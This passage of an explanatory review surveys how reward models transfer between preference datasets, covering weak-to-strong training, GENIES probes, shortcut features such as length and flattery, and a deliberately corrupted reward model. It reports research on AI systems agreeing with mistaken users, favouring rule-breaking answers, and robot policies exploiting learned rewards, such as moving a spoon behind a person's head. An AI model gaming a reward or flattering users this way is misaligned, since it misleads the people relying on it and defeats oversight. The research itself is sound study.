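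Le and colleagues ran such tests with three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets, and tested each model only within the category it was trained on. The datasets still differ a great deal. The table gives average lengths in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Dataset | Basis of the labels | Prompt length | Length of preferred response | Pairs in which the preferred response is longer |
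|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | Human choices between two responses | 162 | 56 | 59% |
| HelpSteer3 | Graded preferences from several annotators | 565 | 389 | 56% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 ratings on several dimensions | 182 | 275 | 56% |
| Anthropic Harmless | Human choices between two responses | 149 | 38 | 43% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Choices of the safer response | 61 | 82 | 38% |
| RAIL | Several criteria for responsible AI | 137 | 47 | 34% |

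The experiments simulate a future in which people must supervise systems more capable than themselves. A small model, the weak teacher, learns from half of a dataset's training pairs with their original (gold) labels. The teacher then labels the other half with probabilities, such as a 70% chance that response A is better than B. A strong model with about 8 billion parameters learns only from these probabilities. In plain training, it tries to match them.

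Three measures compare the strong model with its teacher. If A_w(S, E) is the pairwise accuracy on dataset E of the weak teacher trained on source S, and A_m(S, E) is that of the strong model, then

$$G_{\text{source}} = A_m(S,S) - A_w(S,S), \qquad G_{\text{target}} = A_m(S,T) - A_w(S,T),$$

$$\text{net transfer} = G_{\text{target}} - \max(0,\, -G_{\text{source}}).$$

The source gain is the strong model's score minus its teacher's on held-out pairs from the dataset the strong model was trained on. The target gain, which Le and colleagues call the absolute out-of-distribution gain, is the same difference on a dataset that neither model has seen. The net transfer score is the target gain minus any loss on the source dataset. For example, a Qwen model trained on UltraFeedback scored 0.41 points below its teacher on that dataset and 3.61 points above it on HelpSteer3, so its net transfer score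 is 3.20.

The next table gives the results of plain training in percentage points, averaged over three runs. For the Llama models, the net score equals the target gain because every source gain was positive.

| Source → target | Llama source gain | Llama target gain | Qwen source gain | Qwen target gain | Qwen net transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful → HelpSteer3 | 3.13 | 4.59 | 0.45 | 5.57 | 5.57 |
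| Anthropic Helpful → UltraFeedback | 3.13 | 4.98 | 0.45 | 5.15 | 5.15 |
| HelpSteer3 → Anthropic Helpful | 1.71 | 1.46 | −3.06 | −0.04 | −3.10 |
| HelpSteer3 → UltraFeedback | 1.71 | 4.80 | −3.06 | 0.17 | −2.89 |
| UltraFeedback → Anthropic Helpful | 1.74 | 0.60 | −0.41 | 1.37 | 0.96 |
| UltraFeedback → HelpSteer3 | 1.74 | 5.79 | −0.41 | 3.61 | 3.20 |
| Anthropic Harmless → PKU-SafeRLHF | 3.09 | 1.97 | 1.48 | 2.05 | 2.05 |
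| Anthropic Harmless → RAIL | 3.09 | 0.00 | 1.48 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF → Anthropic Harmless | 4.91 | 2.65 | 0.82 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF → RAIL | 4.91 | 2.26 | 0.82 | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| RAIL → Anthropic Harmless | 1.03 | 2.44 | −0.51 | 1.53 | 1.02 |
| RAIL → PKU-SafeRLHF | 1.03 | 2.04 | −0.51 | 1.72 | 1.21 |

The target gain was positive in 22 of the 24 tests, zero in one and −0.04 in the other. The standard deviation of accuracy between runs was as high as 0.77 points, so the three smallest gains are indistinguishable from zero. Both negative net scores come from the Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3, which already scored 3 points below its teacher on the source dataset.

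Le and colleagues conclude that gains on the source datasets often fail to carry over to the targets, but their averages for plain training suggest a milder problem. The strong models outscored their teachers by 1.2 points on the source datasets and by 2.4 points on the targets, so any advantage they had usually carried over.

### A gain over the teacher can coexist with harm

A positive target gain doesn't rule out negative transfer, because the teacher learned from the same source. Among the Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, the teacher was right on 53.0% of Anthropic Helpful pairs and the strong model on 54.4%, a gain of 1.46 points. Annotators preferred the longer response in 59% of pairs in that dataset, so always picking the longer one would probably have beaten both. The strong Llama model trained on gold HelpSteer3 labels reached only 61.0%, and its Qwen counterpart 58.4%. In the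 harmlessness datasets annotators usually preferred the shorter response, so a developer without target labels wouldn't know to favor the longer one here. But the comparison shows that these reward models transferred hardly anything useful about what Anthropic's annotators wanted.

An older measure divides the source gain by the gap between the teacher and a strong model trained on gold labels. It can mislead in a different way, when that gap is small. For Qwen on PKU-SafeRLHF the gap was 0.08 points, so a gain of 0.82 points counts as recovering more than 1,000% of it.

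None of these measures involves an untuned model, and Le and colleagues did not test one. A model that outputs a single score needs a new scoring layer, which produces meaningless numbers until it is trained, so a fair baseline would be to ask the untuned language model in words which response is better.

### Most of the shortfall remains with gold labels

Le and colleagues also trained strong models directly on gold labels from every dataset. This lets them split the transfer gap into two parts:

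$$\underbrace{A(m_T^{\text{gold}}, T) - A(m_S^{\text{gold}}, T)}_{\text{cost of using the wrong dataset}} \;+\; \underbrace{A(m_S^{\text{gold}}, T) - A(m_S^{\text{weak}}, T)}_{\text{cost of using weak labels}}.$$

The model m_T^gold was trained on gold target labels, m_S^gold on gold source labels, and m_S^weak on the teacher's labels for the source. The table gives each model's percentage accuracy on the target.

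| Source → target | Llama, weak source labels | Llama, gold source labels | Llama, gold target labels | Qwen, weak source labels | Qwen, gold source labels | Qwen, gold target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful → HelpSteer3 | 68.9 | 67.8 | 79.3 | 67.2 | 65.4 | 79.2 |
| Anthropic Helpful → UltraFeedback | 70.5 | 71.5 | 77.3 | 73.7 | 75.2 | 77.4 |
| HelpSteer3 → Anthropic Helpful | 54.4 | 61.0 | 72.6 | 59.4 | 58.4 | 71.3 |
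| HelpSteer3 → UltraFeedback | 68.7 | 73.5 | 77.3 | 67.6 | 71.9 | 77.4 |
| UltraFeedback → Anthropic Helpful | 62.7 | 64.7 | 72.6 | 63.5 | 63.0 | 71.3 |
| UltraFeedback → HelpSteer3 | 70.3 | 71.3 | 79.3 | 70.8 | 69.7 | 79.2 |
| Anthropic Harmless → PKU-SafeRLHF | 92.7 | 92.6 | 89.3 | 90.0 | 93.2 | 88.1 |
| Anthropic Harmless → RAIL | 88.5 | 90.2 | 91.1 | 83.3 | 87.5 | 92.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF → Anthropic Harmless | 64.2 | 64.9 | 72.5 | 64.9 | 64.5 | 72.7 |
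| PKU-SafeRLHF → RAIL | 79.2 | 81.2 | 91.1 | 83.4 | 81.5 | 92.0 |
| RAIL → Anthropic Harmless | 71.1 | 70.2 | 72.5 | 69.3 | 69.6 | 72.7 |
| RAIL → PKU-SafeRLHF | 95.7 | 96.5 | 89.3 | 93.0 | 95.3 | 88.1 |

Plain training leaves an average gap of 6.37 points. Weak labels account for only 1.15 of these, so 5.22 points would remain even if every source label were gold. In 9 of the 24 tests, the model trained on weak source labels did slightly better on the target than the one trained on gold source labels. Le and colleagues propose keeping the model's internal features close to their pretrained state, but this still leaves an average gap of 5.45 points.

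With gold source labels, the gap is much larger for helpfulness (8.4 points) than for harmlessness (2.0 points). This may be because people agree more about what is harmful than about what is helpful, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to tell.

No accuracy in either category fell below 50%, so none of these reward models had learned the opposite of what the target annotators wanted. The practical damage depends on how a developer uses the scores. In one test, Llama reward models had to pick the best of four responses to UltraFeedback prompts, where a random choice would be right 25% of the time. The model was right 53.6% of the time after plain training on UltraFeedback, compared with 45.2% after training on HelpSteer3 and 44.2% after training on Anthropic Helpful. The latter two models therefore trailed by 8.4 and 9.4 points, slightly more than the 6 to 7 points by which they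 trailed on pairs.

### When borrowed labels beat the target's own

Contrary to the usual pattern, both Llama and Qwen scored higher on PKU-SafeRLHF after training on Anthropic Harmless or RAIL than after training on PKU-SafeRLHF's own gold labels. Llama reached 89.3% with the dataset's own labels, 92.6% with Anthropic Harmless and 96.5% with RAIL.

RAIL is the smallest of the three harmlessness datasets, with about 7,900 training pairs against 26,900 for PKU-SafeRLHF, so more data can't explain the result. Perhaps the PKU-SafeRLHF training labels contain errors or fine distinctions that hardly matter in its test set, while the RAIL labels reflect a simpler idea of harm that fits the test set well. This guess would be easy to check by having people relabel a sample.

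Transfer also depended on direction. Training on PKU-SafeRLHF gave Llama only 81.2% on RAIL, about 10 points less than training on RAIL itself, but training on RAIL and testing on PKU-SafeRLHF gave the best transfer in the experiment. A single number for the distance between two datasets can't explain both results. A developer who finds good transfer from A to B therefore can't assume good transfer from B to A.

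### Comparisons with the untrained model

*RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) includes the missing baseline. It uses generative reward models, which write a short critique of two responses and then state which is better. An ordinary chat model can do this before any preference training, so its accuracy is a fair starting point.

Su and colleagues collected about 74,000 preference pairs, split almost evenly among mathematics, code and safety. In mixed-domain training, one model trains on pairs from all three domains and receives a reward whenever its judgment matches the label. Their own method first trains a specialist model for each domain in the same way. A single student model then writes critiques, and the specialist for the relevant domain scores each token by the probability that the specialist would have generated it.

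Neither method used general chat data, so a chat benchmark tests zero-shot transfer. Before training, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 59.43%. Mixed-domain training lowered this by 1.29 points to 58.14%, and the proposed method raised it to 60.98%. Su and colleagues give no margin of error. The three scores match 230, 225 and 236 correct verdicts out of 387. If the test has that many comparisons, mixed-domain training led to five fewer correct verdicts, while chance alone would typically move a single score by about 2.5 points. These differences are too small to establish either harm or benefit.

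Results for creative writing are also inconclusive. The proposed method beat mixed training by 5.3 points when the model had to prefer the best response to every alternative, but scored 2.8 points lower on simple pairs.

The effects are larger when the researchers add one domain at a time. Each figure below is an average over four benchmarks for the same DeepSeek model.

| Training data | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
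|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.70% | 62.93% | 59.91% |
| Mathematics | 83.87% | 68.57% | 56.25% |
| Mathematics and code | 84.71% | 70.50% | 55.73% |
| Mathematics, code and safety | 81.76% | 71.75% | 75.15% |

Training on mathematics alone improved judgements of code by 5.6 points but worsened judgements of safety by 3.7, so one source produced both positive and negative transfer in the same model. Checking whether a solution is correct is useful for both mathematics and code, but a safety judge sometimes has to prefer a polite refusal to a detailed and accurate answer. The proposed method, applied to mathematics alone, worsened safety judgements by about as much.

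Judging by the size of the safety tests, this loss has a standard error of about 1 point, so the choice of test examples probably doesn't explain it, but variation between training runs might. Su and colleagues list two models that were apparently trained on mathematics alone with the same algorithm, yet their scores on the mathematics tests differ by 3 points. Without repeated runs, the loss on safety is plausible but not firmly established.

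Their results for another starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, provide stronger evidence. The table compares this starting model with two models trained with the same algorithm, a safety specialist and one trained on all three domains.

| Safety test | Untrained model | Safety data only | Safety, mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 85.13% | 96.12% | 93.93% |
| RewardBench | 82.57% | 92.70% | 92.16% |
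| RewardBench 2 | 69.78% | 84.67% | 76.22% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 65.96% | 70.91% | 71.47% |
| RMB, pairs | 78.38% | 78.95% | 72.18% |
| RMB, best of several | 61.54% | 65.18% | 53.01% |

The last two columns come close to the formal definition of negative transfer, since they compare the same algorithm trained on the same safety data, with and without data from other domains. Adding mathematics and code lowered accuracy on five of the six tests, by up to 12 points. On both versions of RMB, the mixed model scored well below the untrained one, even though a third of its training pairs were about safety. The pairwise version has over 7,000 examples, so the 6-point drop isn't due to sampling error.

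A developer who tested only on the first four benchmarks would have concluded that mixed training made the model better at judging safety. The damage also depended on the starting model. The same mixed training raised DeepSeek's score on the RMB pairs from 63% to 67%. Qwen started at 78%, so its score had more room to fall.

### Does writing a critique help?

Le and colleagues tested reward models that output only a score, while Su and colleagues tested ones that write critiques. This difference may affect transfer. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude from the literature that many reward models, especially score-only ones, perform worse when the subject or difficulty of the questions changes, or when the reasoning is in a different format.

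Their survey collects nine comparisons from two earlier studies, each between a score-only and a generative reward model built on the same language model. The reward model guided the choice of answer, usually by picking one of several attempts. On unfamiliar physics questions, for example, the chosen answers were right 73% of the time with the generative model and 64% with the score-only one. On the multi-subject test MMLU, the figures were 56.1% and 53.0%.

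Across the comparisons, the generative models led by an average of 4.7 points on tasks like those in their training data and by 5.4 points on unfamiliar ones. The two leads are so similar that there is little sign that generative models are especially resistant to changed tasks. Many of the values were also read from published graphs. None of the comparisons shows how often the language model would have been right without a reward model, so they show which kind of reward model is preferable but not whether either kind did harm.

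### Pooling datasets that disagree

If one source dataset transfers badly, an obvious response is to train on several at once. Su and colleagues explain why this can backfire with an approximation of what one training step does to the loss on domain e:

$$\Delta L_e \approx -\eta\Big[\lambda_e \lVert g_e\rVert^2 + \sum_{d \ne e} \lambda_d \langle g_e, g_d\rangle\Big].$$

The gradient g_d is the direction in which the loss on domain d rises fastest, λ_d is that domain's weight in the mixture, and η is the step size. The first term in the bracket is the benefit from domain e's own data. Each of the other terms helps if its two gradients point in similar directions and hurts if they oppose each other.

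Suppose the gradient for safety is (1, 0) and the gradient for mathematics is (−0.5, 1). Their dot product is −0.5. With equal weights, the bracket is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so safety still improves, but more slowly than it would alone. If safety has a weight of only 0.2, the bracket is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, and safety gets worse even though the mixture includes safety data. In zero-shot transfer, the target's weight is zero, so only the terms from other domains remain.

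The weights are easy to get wrong. Su and colleagues gave the three domains equal numbers of prompts, but critiques of mathematics were longer and made up 63% of the generated tokens, while critiques of safety made up 15%. Training that averages over tokens therefore favours mathematics. When the researchers removed a correction for this imbalance, accuracy fell by 3.4 points on code and 2.5 on safety but hardly changed on mathematics. Differences in dataset size can also skew the weights. Pooling the training pairs of Anthropic Helpful and HelpSteer3 without reweighting would give Anthropic Helpful 87% of the weight.

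Helpfulness and harmlessness are an early and widely used example of objectives that can conflict. If a user asks how to break into a car, full instructions may be the most helpful answer and a refusal the most harmless. Bai and colleagues released separate labels for the two objectives with *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* in 2022. The conflict is measurable in response length. Le and colleagues found that the preferred response is the longer one in 59% of Bai and colleagues' helpfulness pairs but only 43% of the harmlessness pairs. A reward model that learned only to favour longer responses from the helpfulness pairs would therefore do worse than chance on the harmlessness pairs.

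In *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model separately on five sets of labels: Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness sets, and others covering summaries, answers based on web searches and general conversation. They then measured the difference between each model's scores for the preferred and rejected responses in harmlessness pairs. Relative to the untrained model, training on harmlessness shifted these differences in one direction, and training on any of the other four sets shifted them in a different direction. This is consistent with a conflict between the objectives, although a shift in scores doesn't prove that accuracy fell below chance. Averaging the five models' scores gave low accuracy, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to disagreement between the models.

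Pooled training worked better for larger models. The 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on all five sets was less accurate on every set than a model trained on that set alone. With 7 billion parameters, the pooled model was more accurate than the single-set models on summaries, web answers and conversation, and it was less accurate by a smaller margin on helpfulness and harmlessness. A 13-billion-parameter model was not much more accurate. A small model seems to lack the capacity to learn several separate standards, whereas a larger one can often infer from the prompt which standard applies. But a larger model can't reconcile labels that contradict each other on the same kind of prompt.

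Pooling had a less visible cost even when accuracy held up. Zeng and colleagues measured calibration, or whether a model that is 80% sure of its verdicts is right 80% of the time. They sort verdicts into ten groups by confidence and compute

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\big|,$$

where B_m is a group of verdicts and N is their total number. If a model is 90% sure of half its verdicts and right on 75% of them, that group alone adds 0.075. Pooled training generally made this error larger than training on a single set did, because the models gave extreme scores to some responses.

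Zeng and colleagues recalculate each dataset's weight at every training step to keep conflicting gradients small. For the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on helpfulness and harmlessness stayed at about 72%, while the calibration error halved from 0.028 to 0.014. They then used each reward model to pick the best of four responses from a chatbot and trained the chatbot on the chosen ones. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the chatbot trained with the reweighted reward model beat the other in 45%, lost in 32% and tied in the rest.

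Zeng and colleagues take this as evidence that good calibration improves the resulting chatbot. But picking the best of four depends only on the order of the scores, and an overconfident model can still rank responses perfectly. Reweighting probably also improved the ranking of the chatbot's own responses, which accuracy on the original pairs didn't measure. Two reward models can therefore look equally good on a preference dataset but train noticeably different chatbots.

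## Probe experiments: tests that separate the intended preference from its look-alikes

A reward model can do well on a new dataset without having learned what people wanted. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the example of CoinRun, a simple video game. During training the coin always lies at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent that pursues the coin and an agent that just runs right behave identically. Telling the two goals apart requires a level with the coin somewhere else, because more data of the same kind would fit both.

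Running right is a look-alike of the intended goal. A reward model that follows only a look-alike has an accuracy of 1 − q, where q is the share of test pairs on which the look-alike disagrees with the intended preference. If q is 10%, the model is 90% accurate. Testing on a second dataset exposes the problem only if q is larger there, and many preference datasets share the same look-alikes. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes, for example, that longer responses are over-represented among the preferred ones.

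Standard benchmarks contain look-alikes too. *UNMASK* (2026) searched each part of RewardBench 2 for surface features that predict the preferred response. In the safety part, apologetic refusals predicted the label perfectly wherever they appeared. In the factual accuracy part, the label depended heavily on headings. A reward model that simply favoured apologies would therefore gain points for safety.

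### How a probe works

A probe changes the look-alike and leaves the quality of the response alone. *DynaCF* (2026) gives a formal version. Take a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, and rewrite y⁺ as y′, with the same content but neutral formatting, length or tone. With r for the reward model's score, the two margins are

$$m = r(y^+) - r(y^-), \qquad m' = r(y') - r(y^-).$$

The size of the change, |m − m′|, measures how sensitive the model is to the surface feature. If m′ is negative, the preference has flipped.

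Suppose a reward model scores a correct answer 1.5 points above a wrong one when the correct answer is a numbered list, but 0.3 points below it when the same answer is in plain prose. Removing the list lowers the margin by 1.8 points, so the model ranked the correct answer higher only because of the list. If the margin had fallen only to 0.9, the list would have raised the answer's score without changing the ranking.

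### GENIES: 69 shifts and a prize for disobedience

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, built a large set of such tests. They trained reward models from LLaMA, an early family of open language models, on one kind of instruction (the source) and tested them on another (the target), in 69 combinations. In the "extreme" combinations, the target merely looks very different from the source. In the "probing" ones, the target separates following the instruction from a habit that usually goes with it.

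The 30-billion-parameter model generalized well in the extreme combinations. After training on Python programming tasks, it was 84% accurate on questions about US history, and after training on easy pattern puzzles, it was 75% accurate on much harder ones. These results are consistent with the model having learned to judge whether a response follows its instruction.

The probes contradicted this. In one simplified example, the prompt asks for an animal that barks, forbids capital letters, and adds that an answer in capitals would earn $100. The lower-case answer is better, but models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred the answer that broke the rule when the prompt offered a prize for it. Training on mathematics gave 46% accuracy on these prompts, compared with 92% for training on the prompts themselves.

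Clymer and colleagues also tested the untuned model, which can rank two responses by their perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i\Big),$$

where p_i is the probability that the model gives to the i-th of n tokens. The untuned model "prefers" the response with the lower perplexity. If S is the accuracy on the target after source training, Z the accuracy of the untuned model and T the accuracy after target training, the differential elicitation score is

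$$\frac{S - Z}{T}.$$

Dividing by T allows for tasks the model can't do well even with target labels. For some targets, T comes from a cleaned version of the data, so the model can't raise it by learning a giveaway cue. A negative score means negative transfer relative to the untuned model, since the source-trained model ranked the responses less well. For example, one target used questions that invite an intuitive but wrong answer. After training on pattern puzzles, the reward model got 13.2% of them right, compared with 36.8% for the untuned model and 100% after target training, so the score was −0.24.

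Clymer and colleagues selected 15 of the hardest combinations as a benchmark. Ordinary fine-tuning scored below zero on four of them. The table also gives the scores for random guessing and for Mass Mean Shift, the method with the best average. Mass Mean Shift judges new responses using the average difference between the model's internal activity on good and bad source responses.

| Source → target | Ordinary fine-tuning | Mass Mean Shift | Guessing |
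|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions → pattern puzzles | −0.17 | −0.08 | −0.28 |
| General instructions → not copying a user's mistake | −0.10 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| General instructions → giving a wrong answer on request | −0.09 | −0.08 | 0.36 |
| Easy programming tasks → hard ones | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.28 |

Assuming T is 1, the fine-tuned model answered about 61% of the pattern puzzles correctly, which is better than guessing but well below the untuned model's 78%. When the source data always favoured short answers and the target always favoured long ones, the fine-tuned model scored 0.00, compared with 0.52 for guessing. The untuned model was also far below chance, and fine-tuning did not lower its score.

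The score was negative for five of a further eight combinations. Two of the negative scores were large, those for the questions with an intuitive wrong answer and for a test of personality traits after training on mathematics (−0.22). The other three, which included the score for the offers of a prize, were between −0.03 and −0.01, too small to interpret.

For the same target, training could also help or hurt depending on the source. Training on general instructions made the model worse at recognising when a user wanted a wrong answer, but training on programming tasks made it better (+0.25). For copying a user's mistake, training on pattern puzzles gave +0.44, compared with −0.10 for general instructions. This is probably because general instructions come with many agreeable, helpful answers and puzzles do not, but Clymer and colleagues did not test this explanation.

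Mass Mean Shift averaged 0.12 on the 15 combinations, and ordinary fine-tuning averaged 0.04. A score of 0.48 would have matched training on the target. Even Mass Mean Shift was near or below chance on six of the combinations. But the researchers chose these combinations because ordinary fine-tuning transferred poorly on them, so six in 15 is not an estimate of how often transfer fails in general.

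In most of the combinations tested, six target examples among 650 helped enough to change the result completely. A preference for short answers was harder to remove and still misled the model when 10% of the training examples came from the target.

### Was low perplexity the look-alike?

Across the 69 combinations, the fine-tuned model tended to do better where the untuned model already did well (correlation 0.7). The two also made similar mistakes. The fine-tuned model matched the untuned model's perplexity ranking on 70% of target examples, but it was right on only 66% at the task it had trained for.

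One explanation is that low perplexity is itself a look-alike. There are many more ways to disobey an instruction than to follow it, so good responses tend to be more predictable. In the source data for the extreme combinations, the preferred response had the lower perplexity 78% of the time.

Clymer and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways and came to doubt it. If the reward model had learned from the source data to prefer low perplexity, it should have relied on perplexity more when perplexity was a better guide to the preferred response in that data, but the relationship was weak (a correlation of 0.2). They then trained on sources in which the preferred response usually had the higher perplexity. The correlation with low perplexity on the targets should have turned negative, but it disappeared. They suggest instead that a reward model most easily picks up features that were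 common in its pretraining text, such as an agreeable manner, and that these features also lower perplexity. They consider the evidence for this alternative weak.

Newer models show a related pattern. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian (2025) used ten open reward models to score every possible one-token answer to value-laden prompts, and found that the models overvalued frequent tokens. This result fits either explanation, and one-token answers are very different from the answers reward models ordinarily score.

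In 2023 experiments, larger LLaMA models were more accurate on the extreme combinations but not, on average, on the probes, and their mistakes overlapped more with the untuned model's. The largest model had 30 billion parameters, so this trend may not hold for much larger ones.

### Shortcuts in ordinary human preference data

The probes in GENIES rely heavily on text generated by ChatGPT. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for shortcuts in two sets of real human preferences instead. They trained the same reward model, with about 1 billion parameters, on 25 overlapping samples of each dataset. Every pair was in 20 samples and missing from five. For each pair they then calculated

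$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(\text{correct}) \mid \text{pair in training}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p(\text{correct}) \mid \text{pair held out}\big].$$

Suppose people preferred a one-word answer to a long one, and the model gives their choice a probability of 0.9 if it has trained on the pair and 0.3 if it hasn't. The difference of 0.6 suggests that the model memorised the pair as an exception to a general rule.

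The responses in the first dataset, PRISM, came from 21 language models, and which model wrote a response was one of the strongest predictors of memorisation. The reward models favoured responses from certain language models, roughly the ones that people liked. When a generally less popular model had written the better response, the reward models often misjudged the pair unless they had trained on it. This shortcut was unavailable in the second dataset, where all responses came from the same language model. There, the reward models memorised preferences from people who had joined in a second wave of recruitment aimed at people with less formal education.

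For length, by contrast, the reward models applied a general rule that longer, more complex responses are better, and memorised the pairs that broke it. They also tended to favour compliance and had to memorise refusals. On a new dataset, the models would still apply the general rule, but the memorised exceptions would not help. The earlier calculation with length and a noisy quality signal could apply to a real reward model in this way.

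The models still judged most held-out pairs correctly. Verhoeven and colleagues did not alter the features themselves, so the results are associations, and each estimate for held-out pairs rests on only five models. A smaller rerun with a larger model from the same family led to the same conclusions. Verhoeven and colleagues did not test transfer to a second dataset, so the claim that these shortcuts would do harm there is an inference.

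### Probes of newer reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) probed five open reward models, including the one that led RewardBench 2 at the time. Four were recent, and the fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa, a small language model.

Their length test used school mathematics problems. Each reward model compared a wrong answer with a correct one, which was either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). Padding a correct answer should not make a model prefer the wrong one. The older model preferred correct answers far more often when they were padded. Several of the recent models preferred them less often, and sometimes rejected a correct answer because of the padding. The developers of these recent models had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. Accuracy also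 fell by an average of 22.6% when a correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty.

The test for agreement with the user included only questions that the reward model answered correctly without the user's opinion in the prompt, then added that opinion.

| Reward model | Agrees when the user is wrong | Agrees when the user is right |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
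| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 100% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

An ideal model would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. AllenAI-Llama-8B most clearly favors the user's opinion. The DeBERTa model agreed about equally often whether the user was right or wrong, so adding an opinion seems to have disrupted its judgments more generally.

The preference for particular writers was weaker than in PRISM. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each response was of each of ten language models and compared this with its reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, although each reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4. *RewardBench 2* (2025) also reports a slight preference for text from the language model that a reward model was built on.

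*RMGAP* (2026) keeps the responses fixed and changes the prompt. It pairs each of four responses, written in different styles, with a prompt that calls for that style. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits someone who wants the precise legal meaning, while a chatty one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. A reward model that always scores the same style highest can't be right on all four prompts. Skywork-Qwen-8B averaged 70% and Skywork-Llama-8B averaged 68%.

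*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* reports the most drastic result. Its reward model, a retrained Skywork-Llama-8B, carried a preference for harmful medical answers over to finance. Across seven fields other than medicine, it scored the harmful answer higher in 86% of pairs, compared with none before the retraining. Its overall score on RewardBench 2 fell only from 83.8% to 78.5%, still slightly above the unmodified Skywork-Qwen-8B's. A developer who downloaded the model and checked only its benchmark score could easily miss the change.

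The experimenters reversed the labels on purpose, so this result is weak evidence about accidental harm. Their control is more relevant because it used 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the label favoured the politer one. After training on these pairs, the model preferred the harmful answer in about 8% of pairs from the other seven fields, up from zero. This is mild negative transfer from labels that never favoured a harmful answer. On a separate set of open-ended questions, the rate stayed below 1%.

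The 2023 pattern therefore holds in part. Recent reward models still rely on look-alikes, but the simple preference for length has weakened or reversed, and the better models favour a mistaken user's view less often than the older one did. Most of the newer probes compare a reward model with the correct answer or with human judgement, not with the same model before preference training, so they show that shortcuts exist but not that this training made the model worse. They also cover only open models of up to 27 billion parameters and a few commercial chatbots acting as judges, so they provide little evidence about the largest developers' private reward models.

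### Do crafted probes exaggerate the problem?

Researchers write probes to make models fail, so a high failure rate on them may be a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary use. Some apparent failures may also not be real, since people may like the feature that the researchers treat as a distraction.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) addressed the second concern by asking people to judge the probes. They exaggerated one feature of a response at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Because rewriting can introduce other changes, they had a language model rewrite each altered response to reverse the exaggeration, then paired the altered response with that version. Three people judged each pair, with 100 pairs per feature.

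The reward models preferred lists 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists too, and the models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. They disagreed on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness, and in 39.4% of judgements averaged over all five features. Without human judges, the probe would have wrongly ranked lists among the worst problems.

The concern about ordinary use is partly right as well. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a slight preference for longer and more positive responses, but concluded that these factors alone could not explain the model's decisions. We can put the objection as a formula. If a reward model has accuracy a where the look-alike agrees with the intended preference and accuracy b where it disagrees, its overall accuracy is

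$$(1-q)\,a + q\,b.$$

Suppose a reward model is right on 95% of pairs where the intended preference and its look-alike agree (a) and on 20% of pairs where they disagree (b). If they disagree on 2% of pairs (q), overall accuracy is 93.5%, only 1.5 points below that of a model that is right 95% of the time everywhere. If a new task raises q to 40%, accuracy falls to 65%. A probe measures b but not q, which depends on the target task, so a developer also needs a sample of target pairs.

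But q can also rise when the task stays the same, because a policy trained on the reward moves towards behaviour that earns high scores. Tien, He and colleagues demonstrated this with three simulated robot tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). They trained reward models on 52,326 synthetic preference pairs per task, then trained policies on the learned rewards and on the true ones.

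| Task | Test accuracy of the learned reward | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the failing policy higher than the successful one, so the failure came from the reward and not from the policy's training.

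In the recordings for the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front, so the signed difference between their positions, which becomes negative when the spoon is behind the mouth, predicted success about as well as the distance did. The reward model learned to favour a smaller signed difference, so the robot could earn more reward by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

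These experiments used the same task to learn the reward and train the policy, so the policies' shortfall on the true reward is not evidence of negative transfer between tasks. They do show that high test accuracy does little to prevent bad behaviour once a policy starts to exploit a look-alike. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse behaviour than others that had trained on less data and reached 98.5%. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved behaviour in the reaching task but not in the feeding task, because the true reward there depended on the misleading input.

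## Comparisons of starting models: biases present before any preference label

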